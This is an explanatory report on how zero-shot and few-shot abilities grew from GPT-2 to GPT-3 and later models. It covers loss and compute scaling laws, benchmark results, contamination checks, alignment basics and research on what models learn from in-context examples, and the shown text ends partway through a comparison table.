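# From GPT-3 to GPT-4, PaLM and LLaMA: how zero-shot and few-shot ability grew with scale, and why it mattered for alignment

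## How language models are trained, scaled and prompted

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a given text. Between 2020 and 2023, the largest of these models changed how people use computers to work with language. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), Google's PaLM (2022) and Meta's LLaMA (2023) could each translate, summarise and answer questions. Users chose the task by typing some text, called a prompt, and could switch tasks by changing the prompt.

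Before GPT-3, almost every task needed its own training set. To build a system that answers questions about a passage, a team took a general model and trained it further on passages, questions and correct answers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who built GPT-3 at OpenAI, wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They objected to the cost of collecting these examples. They also warned that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, so its score on the matching benchmark may overstate how well it does the task. They added that people seldom need such a dataset, because an instruction or a couple of examples is usually enough.

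### Tokens, prediction and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which usually range in length from a single character to a whole word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example of "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where a tokenizer may keep the common words whole but split the city's name into "Lei" and "den". Using only whole words would require a huge vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle words it had not seen before. Using single characters avoids that problem but turns every text into a very long sequence. Byte pair encoding, a common compromise, starts with the smallest units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

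Pretraining consists of predicting the next token, over and over, across a very large body of text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The text supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything. The measure of error is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

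$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat" and continues "on the mat", and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8 and "mat" 0.1. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is 1.07, and most of it comes from "mat". If further training raises the probability of "mat" to 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.61. The loss can never reach zero on real text, because even a human reader couldn't be certain which word follows "The cat sat on the".

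*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, gave a reason to expect that predicting text would teach a model to translate or answer questions. Ordinary language can state a task, its input and the right output in one continuous text, and the web is full of such texts. GPT-2's training data, for instance, quoted a speaker who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" well at that point has done a small piece of translation.

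More formally, supervised training on a task minimises the same loss as language modelling, but counts it only over the tokens of the answer. A model that reached the lowest possible loss over all tokens would therefore also reach it over the answers. This holds at the ideal minimum, which no real training run reaches. In preliminary experiments on a simplified version of the problem, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

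### Parameters and training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At each step, the training program runs some text through the model and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction.

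Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated what this costs. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 2N arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Computing the gradient takes roughly twice as many, 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N, and the whole training run costs

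$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The estimate omits the operations the model uses to compare tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues also omitted these, estimating that they typically account for less than a tenth of the total. For GPT-3, they used 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about ten years to do that many.

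The formula also shows that developers can use similar amounts of compute to train very different models. Brown and colleagues trained a smaller version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model from 2019, had only 355 million parameters but saw 2,000 billion tokens in training. Both took between 4 and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A bigger model therefore doesn't always take more training compute, and anyone comparing models has to state which of the two varies. In the GPT-3 family, size and compute rose together because all eight models, from 125 million parameters up, were trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest took about 1,400 times the compute of the smallest.

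The direct effect of the extra compute is lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly but slowly as parameters, data and compute grow. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, as long as data is not the bottleneck. Only tests on tasks such as translation can show whether a drop of that size makes a model more useful.

### One task, four set-ups

Brown and colleagues distinguished four ways of getting a language model to do a task, and illustrated them with English-to-French translation. In the example, the model should translate "cheese" as "fromage".

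Fine-tuning continues the training on pairs from the task, and changes the parameters as it goes:

```
bread => pain            (adjust the parameters)
window => fenêtre        (adjust the parameters)
... thousands more pairs ...
cheese =>
```

In the zero-shot setting the model receives an instruction and no examples:

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

The one-shot setting adds a single example:

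```
Translate English to French:
bread => pain
cheese =>
```

And the few-shot setting adds several:

```
Translate English to French:
bread => pain
window => fenêtre
grey cat => chat gris
cheese =>
```

Only fine-tuning changes the parameters. If θ stands for the parameters after pretraining, the model computes p_θ(next token | prompt) for all three prompts, with the same θ and a different text after the bar. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new values, which affect the model's response to every later input, related to the task or not, whereas a prompt affects only the output generated from it. Adapting to a task from the text of the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

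A few-shot prompt for GPT-3 usually held between 10 and 100 examples, because the model's context window, the most text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning uses far more data, and up to 2020 it had also given much better results. The zero-shot setting is the most convenient of the four, but Brown and colleagues thought it sometimes "unfairly hard". Someone told only to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include, and an example would show them.

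To score a language model on multiple-choice questions, testers generally compute the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable option as its answer. On open questions, they let the model write an answer and compare it with a reference answer. "Exact match" counts only identical answers as correct. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words and runs from 0 to 100.

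### GPT-2, and what "zero-shot" meant in 2019

GPT-2 is the natural starting point for this history, mostly because its results were so poor. Radford and colleagues trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested it on standard tasks without fine-tuning. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called its reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation "rudimentary". The table gives the scores. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a translation or summary overlaps with one that a person wrote, and higher scores are better.

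| Task | What the prompt held | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage, the conversation so far, the new question | 55 F1 | 89 F1 for people |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions with answers, then the new question | 4.1% exact match | 30–50% for systems that search documents |
| English to French | Example sentence pairs, then the new sentence | 5 BLEU | Slightly below word-by-word substitution |
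| French to English | Example sentence pairs, then the new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| News summaries | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |

GPT-2's most encouraging result was on CoQA, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs they had trained on. But it often relied on crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. The French results are less bad than they look, because the researchers had tried to filter out foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data. Still, they judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

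On a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest model in its family, which had 117 million parameters. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that limited size had been holding such systems back. They were extrapolating from only four models, all small by later standards, but later results supported them. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, reached 29.9% on the same benchmark with a few-shot prompt.

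Radford and colleagues called all of these results zero-shot because the model's parameters stayed fixed, but the prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples, as the table's second column shows. Brown and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in a footnote, noting that a model given demonstrations is "not truly learning from zero examples" even if its parameters aren't updated. They therefore defined zero-shot and few-shot by the number of demonstrations in the prompt, and this report does the same. By that definition GPT-2's 4.1% on factual questions was a few-shot result, so comparing it with GPT-3's zero-shot score of 14.6% on the same questions understates the gap between the models.

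### Learned from the prompt, or recognised?

The same footnote left open the harder question of whether a model that does a task after seeing a few examples learned the task from them, or learned it during pretraining and only recognised from the examples which task the user wants. The translation prompt above must be largely a case of recognition. The example "bread => pain" does not reveal that the French for cheese is "fromage", so the model must have learned that during pretraining, and the examples can only indicate that the user wants French. If the prompt instead defines a made-up word and asks for a sentence that uses it, the model cannot have learned the definition during pretraining.

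Brown and colleagues saw a spectrum between working out a task from the examples and recognising it from training, and thought that GPT-3's place on it might vary from task to task. Their tests could not show where GPT-3 fell, because accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the examples and measure the effect.

A low zero-shot score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, as GPT-2's results on LAMBADA show. In this test, the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66% right, and most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Nothing in the input indicated that the next word had to be the last. When Radford and colleagues added a filter to roughly rule out such words, accuracy rose to 63.24% with the same parameters, so about ten points of the apparent inability came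 from a failure to convey the task.

### Alignment

Alignment means making a model act as its users and developers intend. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) included both a user's explicit instructions and unstated intentions, such as that the answer should be true. Their working standard, taken from Askell and colleagues (2021), was that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict, most clearly when a user asks for help with something harmful.

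Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a web page would contain next, which is often not what a user wants. On the web, the line "Explain why the sky is blue" might come from a school worksheet, where a likely continuation is another exercise. A prompt that repeats a popular myth may well be followed by more of the myth. A larger model with a lower loss predicts these continuations better, which does not help someone who wanted an explanation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore described the pretraining objective as misaligned, and held that making models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent. A careful few-shot prompt partly avoids the problem by making a useful answer the likely continuation, but the user still has to specify the task. Brown and colleagues had already expected pure prediction to run into limits, partly because it gives every token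 the same weight regardless of its importance. One remedy they suggested was to learn the objective from people, which Ouyang and colleagues later did using human ratings of the model's answers.

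## GPT-3 in 2020: few-shot ability grows with size

GPT-2's scores were low, but they rose with size across the four models in its family. Early in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues expressed the effect of size as a formula. The formula gave OpenAI reason to expect further gains from a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, before anyone had trained one.

### The power law for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and compared their losses. They left out the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token and its position, because the trend was cleaner without them. The losses fitted a power law:

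$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N},\qquad \alpha_N\approx 0.076,\quad N_c\approx 8.8\times10^{13}$$

The value of N_c depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how much a larger model helps. If N grows tenfold, the constant cancels out:

$$\frac{L(10N)}{L(N)}=10^{-0.076}\approx 0.84$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 16%, whatever the starting size. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.52 after one tenfold increase and to 2.11 after another, so each increase takes a smaller absolute amount off the loss. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

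Similar laws hold for the other two quantities. The exponent is about 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute, so a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 20% and 11% respectively. Each law applies only when nothing else is the bottleneck. For instance, if the model grows while the dataset stays fixed, the model eventually overfits and the gains stop. Models with the same number of parameters reached almost the same loss even when their depths and widths were very different. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Other researchers revised this advice in 2022.

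Taken literally, the formula predicts that loss falls towards zero as models grow, which is impossible because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere but saw no sign of it in their data. Later researchers usually added a constant, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts:

$$L(X)=\epsilon+\left(\frac{X_0}{X}\right)^{\alpha_X}$$

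Here X is parameters, tokens or compute, and ε is the part of the loss (technically, the cross-entropy) that no amount of scaling can remove. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still an open question why the rest of the loss should follow a power law. Anyone who extrapolates the curve is therefore relying on its fit so far, without a settled theory of when it should stop fitting.

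Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers, the type of neural network used in all the GPT models, with an older type, the LSTM. The two predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well, but the LSTMs did worse than the Transformers on later ones. Among Transformers, the loss fell more steeply along the passage in larger models, which suggested that larger models were quicker to pick up patterns in the preceding text. Few-shot prompts rely on this ability, because the model has to use the examples earlier in the prompt to produce the answer.

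### Eight models trained on the same text

Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with scale much as loss did, because it draws on many skills that a model has to store in its parameters. To test this, they trained eight GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly two or three times the size of the one before. The largest is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so a sharp rise at the end of a chart may partly reflect that gap.

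About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of this text to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled text of known quality. An enlarged version of GPT-2's web collection made up another 22%, and books and Wikipedia made up most of the rest. The better sources were sampled more often, so the largest model was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

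In the few-shot setting, the team drew examples at random from the task's training set for each test question. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where possible they tried several numbers of examples on separate data and used the number that worked best. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, and the fine-tuned systems they compared it with were much smaller models, so the results can't show how much fine-tuning would have improved GPT-3.

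GPT-3's network was almost the same as GPT-2's, but nobody had yet compared zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot results over such a range of model sizes. *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a sceptical forum post, argued that the similarity made the name "GPT-3" misleading, since GPT-2 had already demonstrated what much larger Transformers could do. That criticism is fair as far as the architecture is concerned.

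Brown and colleagues extended the trend of loss against compute by another factor of a hundred and found that loss departed only slightly, if at all, from the predicted power law.

### Scores with no examples, one example and several

The table gives a selection of GPT-3's results. All scores are percentages correct, except CoQA, which uses F1, and translation, which uses BLEU.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
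|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

The TriviaQA result was the most impressive of these. GPT-3 matched the earlier record with one example in the prompt and beat it with more, using only what its parameters had retained. The system that held that record had trained on such questions and searched an index of 21 million documents. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 85.0 F1, thirty points above GPT-2 and a few points below people.

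Examples helped much more on some tests than on others. They added 7 points on TriviaQA and 27 on WebQuestions, although both consist of short factual questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. If so, part of the gain came from showing GPT-3 what an acceptable answer looked like, and the low zero-shot score understated how many questions it could answer. LAMBADA is a similar case, and GPT-2 had already lost points on it because the task was unclear. For GPT-3, the team presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Several examples in this format raised the score by ten points, but a single example lowered it, perhaps because one wasn't enough to make the pattern recognisable.

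The French scores warrant some caution. The team found GPT-3 far better at translating into English than out of it, unsurprisingly, since 93% of its training words were English. They also doubted that 35.0 was the true record for French to English, because they did not know the translation literature well.

The GPT-3 paper compared prompting with fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 when prompted with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a Google model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 therefore beat BERT-Large with very little labelled data, but it had about 500 times as many parameters and was still well behind the best system.

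Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 write news articles from a headline and a subtitle. Without examples, the model often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it, so they put three real articles in the prompt. They then showed articles of about 200 words to US participants, roughly 80 for each model, and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants recognised the work of a deliberately bad model 86% of the time, that of the 125-million-parameter model 76% of the time, and that of GPT-3 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Articles of about 500 words were no easier to tell apart. The team noted that such fluency would help people with harmful uses as well as good ones.

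### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful test because testers can generate new problems at random. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 problems of each kind in plain language, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and accepted only the exact answer. The table shows the percentage of addition problems that each model got right.

| Parameters | Two digits, zero-shot | Two digits, one-shot | Two digits, few-shot | Three digits, few-shot |
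|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

Accuracy on three-digit addition barely changed across the six smallest models, then rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest. No one would have expected this jump from the smooth curve for loss, and since 2022 researchers have disputed whether such jumps are real or come from how testers score the answers. GPT-3's accuracy also fell quickly as the numbers got longer, to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

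GPT-3 might simply have memorised sums from the web, so the team searched the training data for their three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000. A similar search for the subtraction problems found 2. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the search would miss sums written in other ways, such as in a table. But GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was working sums out badly rather than recalling memorised answers.

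### The gap between zero-shot and few-shot

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compared these settings across model sizes. Larger models did better in all of them, and on many tasks the few-shot score rose faster than the zero-shot score. On WebQuestions, examples in the prompt raised the 125-million-parameter model's score by less than 4 points, from 1.8% to 5.5%. The gain was 25 points at 13 billion parameters and 27 points at 175 billion. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are perhaps better at learning from the prompt.

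But the pattern has many exceptions. On TriviaQA, the gain from examples grew from 3 points to 16 at 13 billion parameters, then shrank to 7 for the full GPT-3 because its zero-shot score had risen sharply. On ARC, a set of school science questions, examples brought only small and inconsistent gains even at the largest size. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with many.

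Measuring the gain from examples in percentage points also makes it hard to interpret. A small model that cannot do a task scores near zero with or without examples, so the gap between its few-shot and zero-shot scores has to be narrow. Once few-shot accuracy on addition had reached 100%, the gap could only shrink as the zero-shot score rose. Between these extremes, the gap could widen because larger models learn better from examples, or because the examples only tell the model which task to do and larger models are better at the task.

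The word puzzles give somewhat stronger evidence. In one, the team inserted a random symbol or space between all the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 27% with a hundred. Accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples in larger models. Puzzles like these are unlikely to occur on the web, so Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seemed to learn them from the prompt, though they said they couldn't be certain what was in the training data.

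Many readers met the finding through a single chart, which averaged scores on 42 benchmarks and showed the few-shot average rising faster with model size than the zero-shot and one-shot averages. Brown and colleagues cautioned that the chart was not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". The average combines yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half right, with tasks where guessing gets almost nothing right, and a large gain on a few tasks can hide the lack of any gain on others. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, still reproduced a version of the chart as evidence that large models "can perform surprisingly well given minimal context". The chart is a reasonable rough summary of the trend, but it is little help in predicting how GPT-3 will do on any particular task.

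### Where GPT-3 failed

On some benchmarks neither size nor examples did much good.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (Word in Context) | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (ANLI, round 3) | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| High-school English exams (RACE-h) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
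| Questions in a teacher–student dialogue (QuAC, F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

In Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-3 did no better, although the team tried several ways of phrasing the question. In ANLI, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or may or may not be true, so guessing gives about 33%. Its writers deliberately collected items that language models got wrong. All the smaller models stayed at chance, and GPT-3 effectively did too on the second of the three rounds. It scored clearly above chance only on the third round, when given examples, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system.

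On RACE, examples raised GPT-3's score by about one point, and the best fine-tuned system scored nearly twice as high. On QuAC, GPT-3 scored 13 points below an early baseline built on ELMo, an older language model. GPT-3 did much better on CoQA, although both tests use conversational questions about a passage. QuAC answers must be spans of text from the passage, and the team thought GPT-3's reading scores depended heavily on the answer format.

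Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the hard tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that GPT-3 may do poorly on these because it reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence without access to the second. Models such as BERT read in both directions at once. The team expected a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size to do better on such tasks, though they had not trained one. Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, later beat chance on Word in Context, one of the tasks GPT-3 had failed, so beating chance on that task did not require a bidirectional model.

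No model could recover words spelled backwards, such as "objects" from "stcejbo". Even with a hundred examples, GPT-3 succeeded less than 1% of the time. Tokenization is a plausible reason. A token covered about 0.7 of a word on average, so the model seldom received individual letters and had to have learned how each token was spelled before it could rearrange them. But GPT-3 solved 40% of the easier anagrams, which present the same obstacle, so tokenization can't be the only reason.

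### Had the model seen the tests?

When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include the benchmarks used to test it. Brown and colleagues had meant to delete any overlap before training, but a bug left some of it in, especially in long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated how much the overlap had raised the model's scores.

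For each benchmark, OpenAI flagged every example that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long depending on the benchmark, with any training document. It then recomputed GPT-3's score on the unflagged examples, which should be lower if the model had memorised answers. OpenAI flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. The TriviaQA score went from 71.2% to 71.3% without the 17% of questions that were flagged. On CoQA, where 64% were flagged, the score rose by about a point. Overlap of this kind therefore does not explain GPT-3's best-known results.

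High overlap often turned out to be harmless on inspection. In QuAC and two other reading benchmarks, for example, over 90% of the examples were suspect, but wherever the team checked, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions or answers. Two cases were less comfortable:

- In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, they flagged 29% of the examples, and the score was 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop despite having much less capacity to memorise, so the flagged examples may just have been easier. The team could not prove it and put an asterisk on the result.
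- In the Winograd test, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, 132 of the 273 items were in the training data in another format. The score fell by 2.6%, and this result got an asterisk too.

They dropped several other benchmarks entirely, because the training data contained almost all of their text.

The method can leave too few clean examples for a reliable comparison. For QuAC, only 38 of more than 7,000 examples were clean, and GPT-3 scored ten points higher on them, a gap that more likely reflects those particular examples than memorisation. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that clean examples may differ in difficulty from the others. An easier clean set could hide a real effect of memorisation, though they thought it unlikely that the two would cancel out on so many benchmarks at once. Matching runs of words also misses paraphrased or translated questions. The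 study is good evidence against wholesale copying of answers, but weaker evidence against subtler help from the training data.

### Limitations that benchmarks did not capture

Some of GPT-3's faults only became apparent in longer texts, where it repeated itself, lost coherence, contradicted itself and occasionally inserted an unrelated sentence. Brown and colleagues also noticed informally that it had trouble with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?", even though it had set a record on PIQA, a benchmark meant to test that sort of knowledge.

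GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, but only after pretraining on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. It was also expensive and inconvenient to run. The team suggested distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate the large one on a narrower range of tasks, but had no experience of doing this with a model so large.

Brown and colleagues also saw limits in training a model only to predict text. GPT-3 had learned about the world without pictures or physical interaction, and they thought a useful assistant might be better understood as something that acts towards a goal than as something that predicts words. They considered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning a promising addition. GPT-3 had absorbed biases from its training text, and they were especially concerned that it might produce stereotyped or prejudiced content.

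## What a model takes from the examples in its prompt

GPT-3's scores left open whether it learned tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognised tasks it had already learned in training. Researchers have since tested this by giving models examples with wrong answers, and by switching off parts of a model to see which ones it needs. The results suggest that models do both, and that the balance depends on the model's size and the task.

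### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that examples help a model to choose among tasks it already knows. Their theory starts from the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the words so far what kind of document this is. Xie and colleagues called this hidden property the concept, and argued that the model makes the same inference when a prompt contains several examples of one task:

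$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concept}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Take a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Suppose that the model considers only two tasks, giving a nationality (A) and giving an occupation (B), and that it starts with a probability of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If we treat the examples as independent, each one multiplies the odds by how much better A predicts it than B does:

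$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{examples})}{P(B\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_i\frac{p(\text{example}_i\mid A)}{p(\text{example}_i\mid B)}$$

Suppose each example is 12 times as probable under A as under B, and the model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.7 if the task is nationality and 0.02 if it is occupation. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the examples take effect.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Probability of "Polish" |
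|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 432 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.70 |

The last column cannot rise above 0.7, no matter how many examples the prompt includes, because none of them contains information about Marie Curie. On this account, examples can help the model use information it already has but can't add to it.

Real prompts complicate the inference because they join examples in a way that ordinary text rarely does. Few biographies, for instance, jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still makes the best possible prediction, as long as each example reveals more about the task than the odd format obscures. Their proof covers artificial documents with a simple statistical structure and assumes that the task is among the concepts in the pretraining data.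 They also trained small networks on such documents and found that the shared concepts were crucial for in-context learning. Larger networks made better use of examples even when their pretraining loss was the same.

Later researchers have disagreed about how literally to take this account. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes work in which Transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of functions absent from pretraining. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break a rule that any Bayesian learner must obey: when the order of the examples carries no information, the learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. The account is probably best treated as a useful approximation.

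### Random labels barely matter

If examples mainly identify the task, it should matter little whether their answers are right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the examples random labels, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". They tried six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every model. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

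Other changes lowered scores more. When the team replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from a text, but made almost no difference when it scored each label by how probable that label made the text. Leaving out either the texts or the labels, so that the prompt no longer showed pairs, was about as bad as giving no examples. The examples helped mostly by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how the two were laid out.

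Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. The models did learn in a looser sense, since they adapted to the format and answered more accurately. The averages also hide some large effects. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. Labels that were always wrong lowered its overall classification score by nearly 10 points, although it still did better than with no examples.

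### Larger models follow flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Their prompts labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, while one that ignored them would score as usual. Each prompt held 16 examples per label, and the team averaged results over six two-way classification tasks.

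Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the prompt were flipped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's later models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing, so flipped labels could stop it from reliably giving the answers it had learned in pretraining but could not make it consistently give the flipped ones.

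In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. This hurt small models much more than large ones. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and scored well above it at 540 billion. The PaLM results are the best evidence that size matters, because the three models had the same training data. The results from OpenAI's later models are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had not published their sizes and the models may have differed in other ways.

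### Recognising a task and learning one

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because random labels and flipped labels are very different evidence. In a two-way task, about half of the random labels are right. On the Bayesian account, the right and wrong labels push the odds in opposite directions and roughly cancel out, which leaves the model with what it learned in pretraining. A model could therefore do fairly well with random labels whether it ignores labels or weighs every one. Thirty-two flipped labels all push the odds the same way, so only a model that ignores them, or gives them very little weight, will keep answering as usual.

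Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the texts and labels, regardless of how they are paired. Task learning means learning the pairing from the examples. The table shows how each experiment would label a favourable review in the prompt.

| Labels | The review's label | What the model needs for a high score |
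|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Either ability |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Task recognition |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", with a fixed meaning within each prompt | Task learning |
| Flipped, scored against the examples | "negative" | Task learning that overrides the word's meaning |

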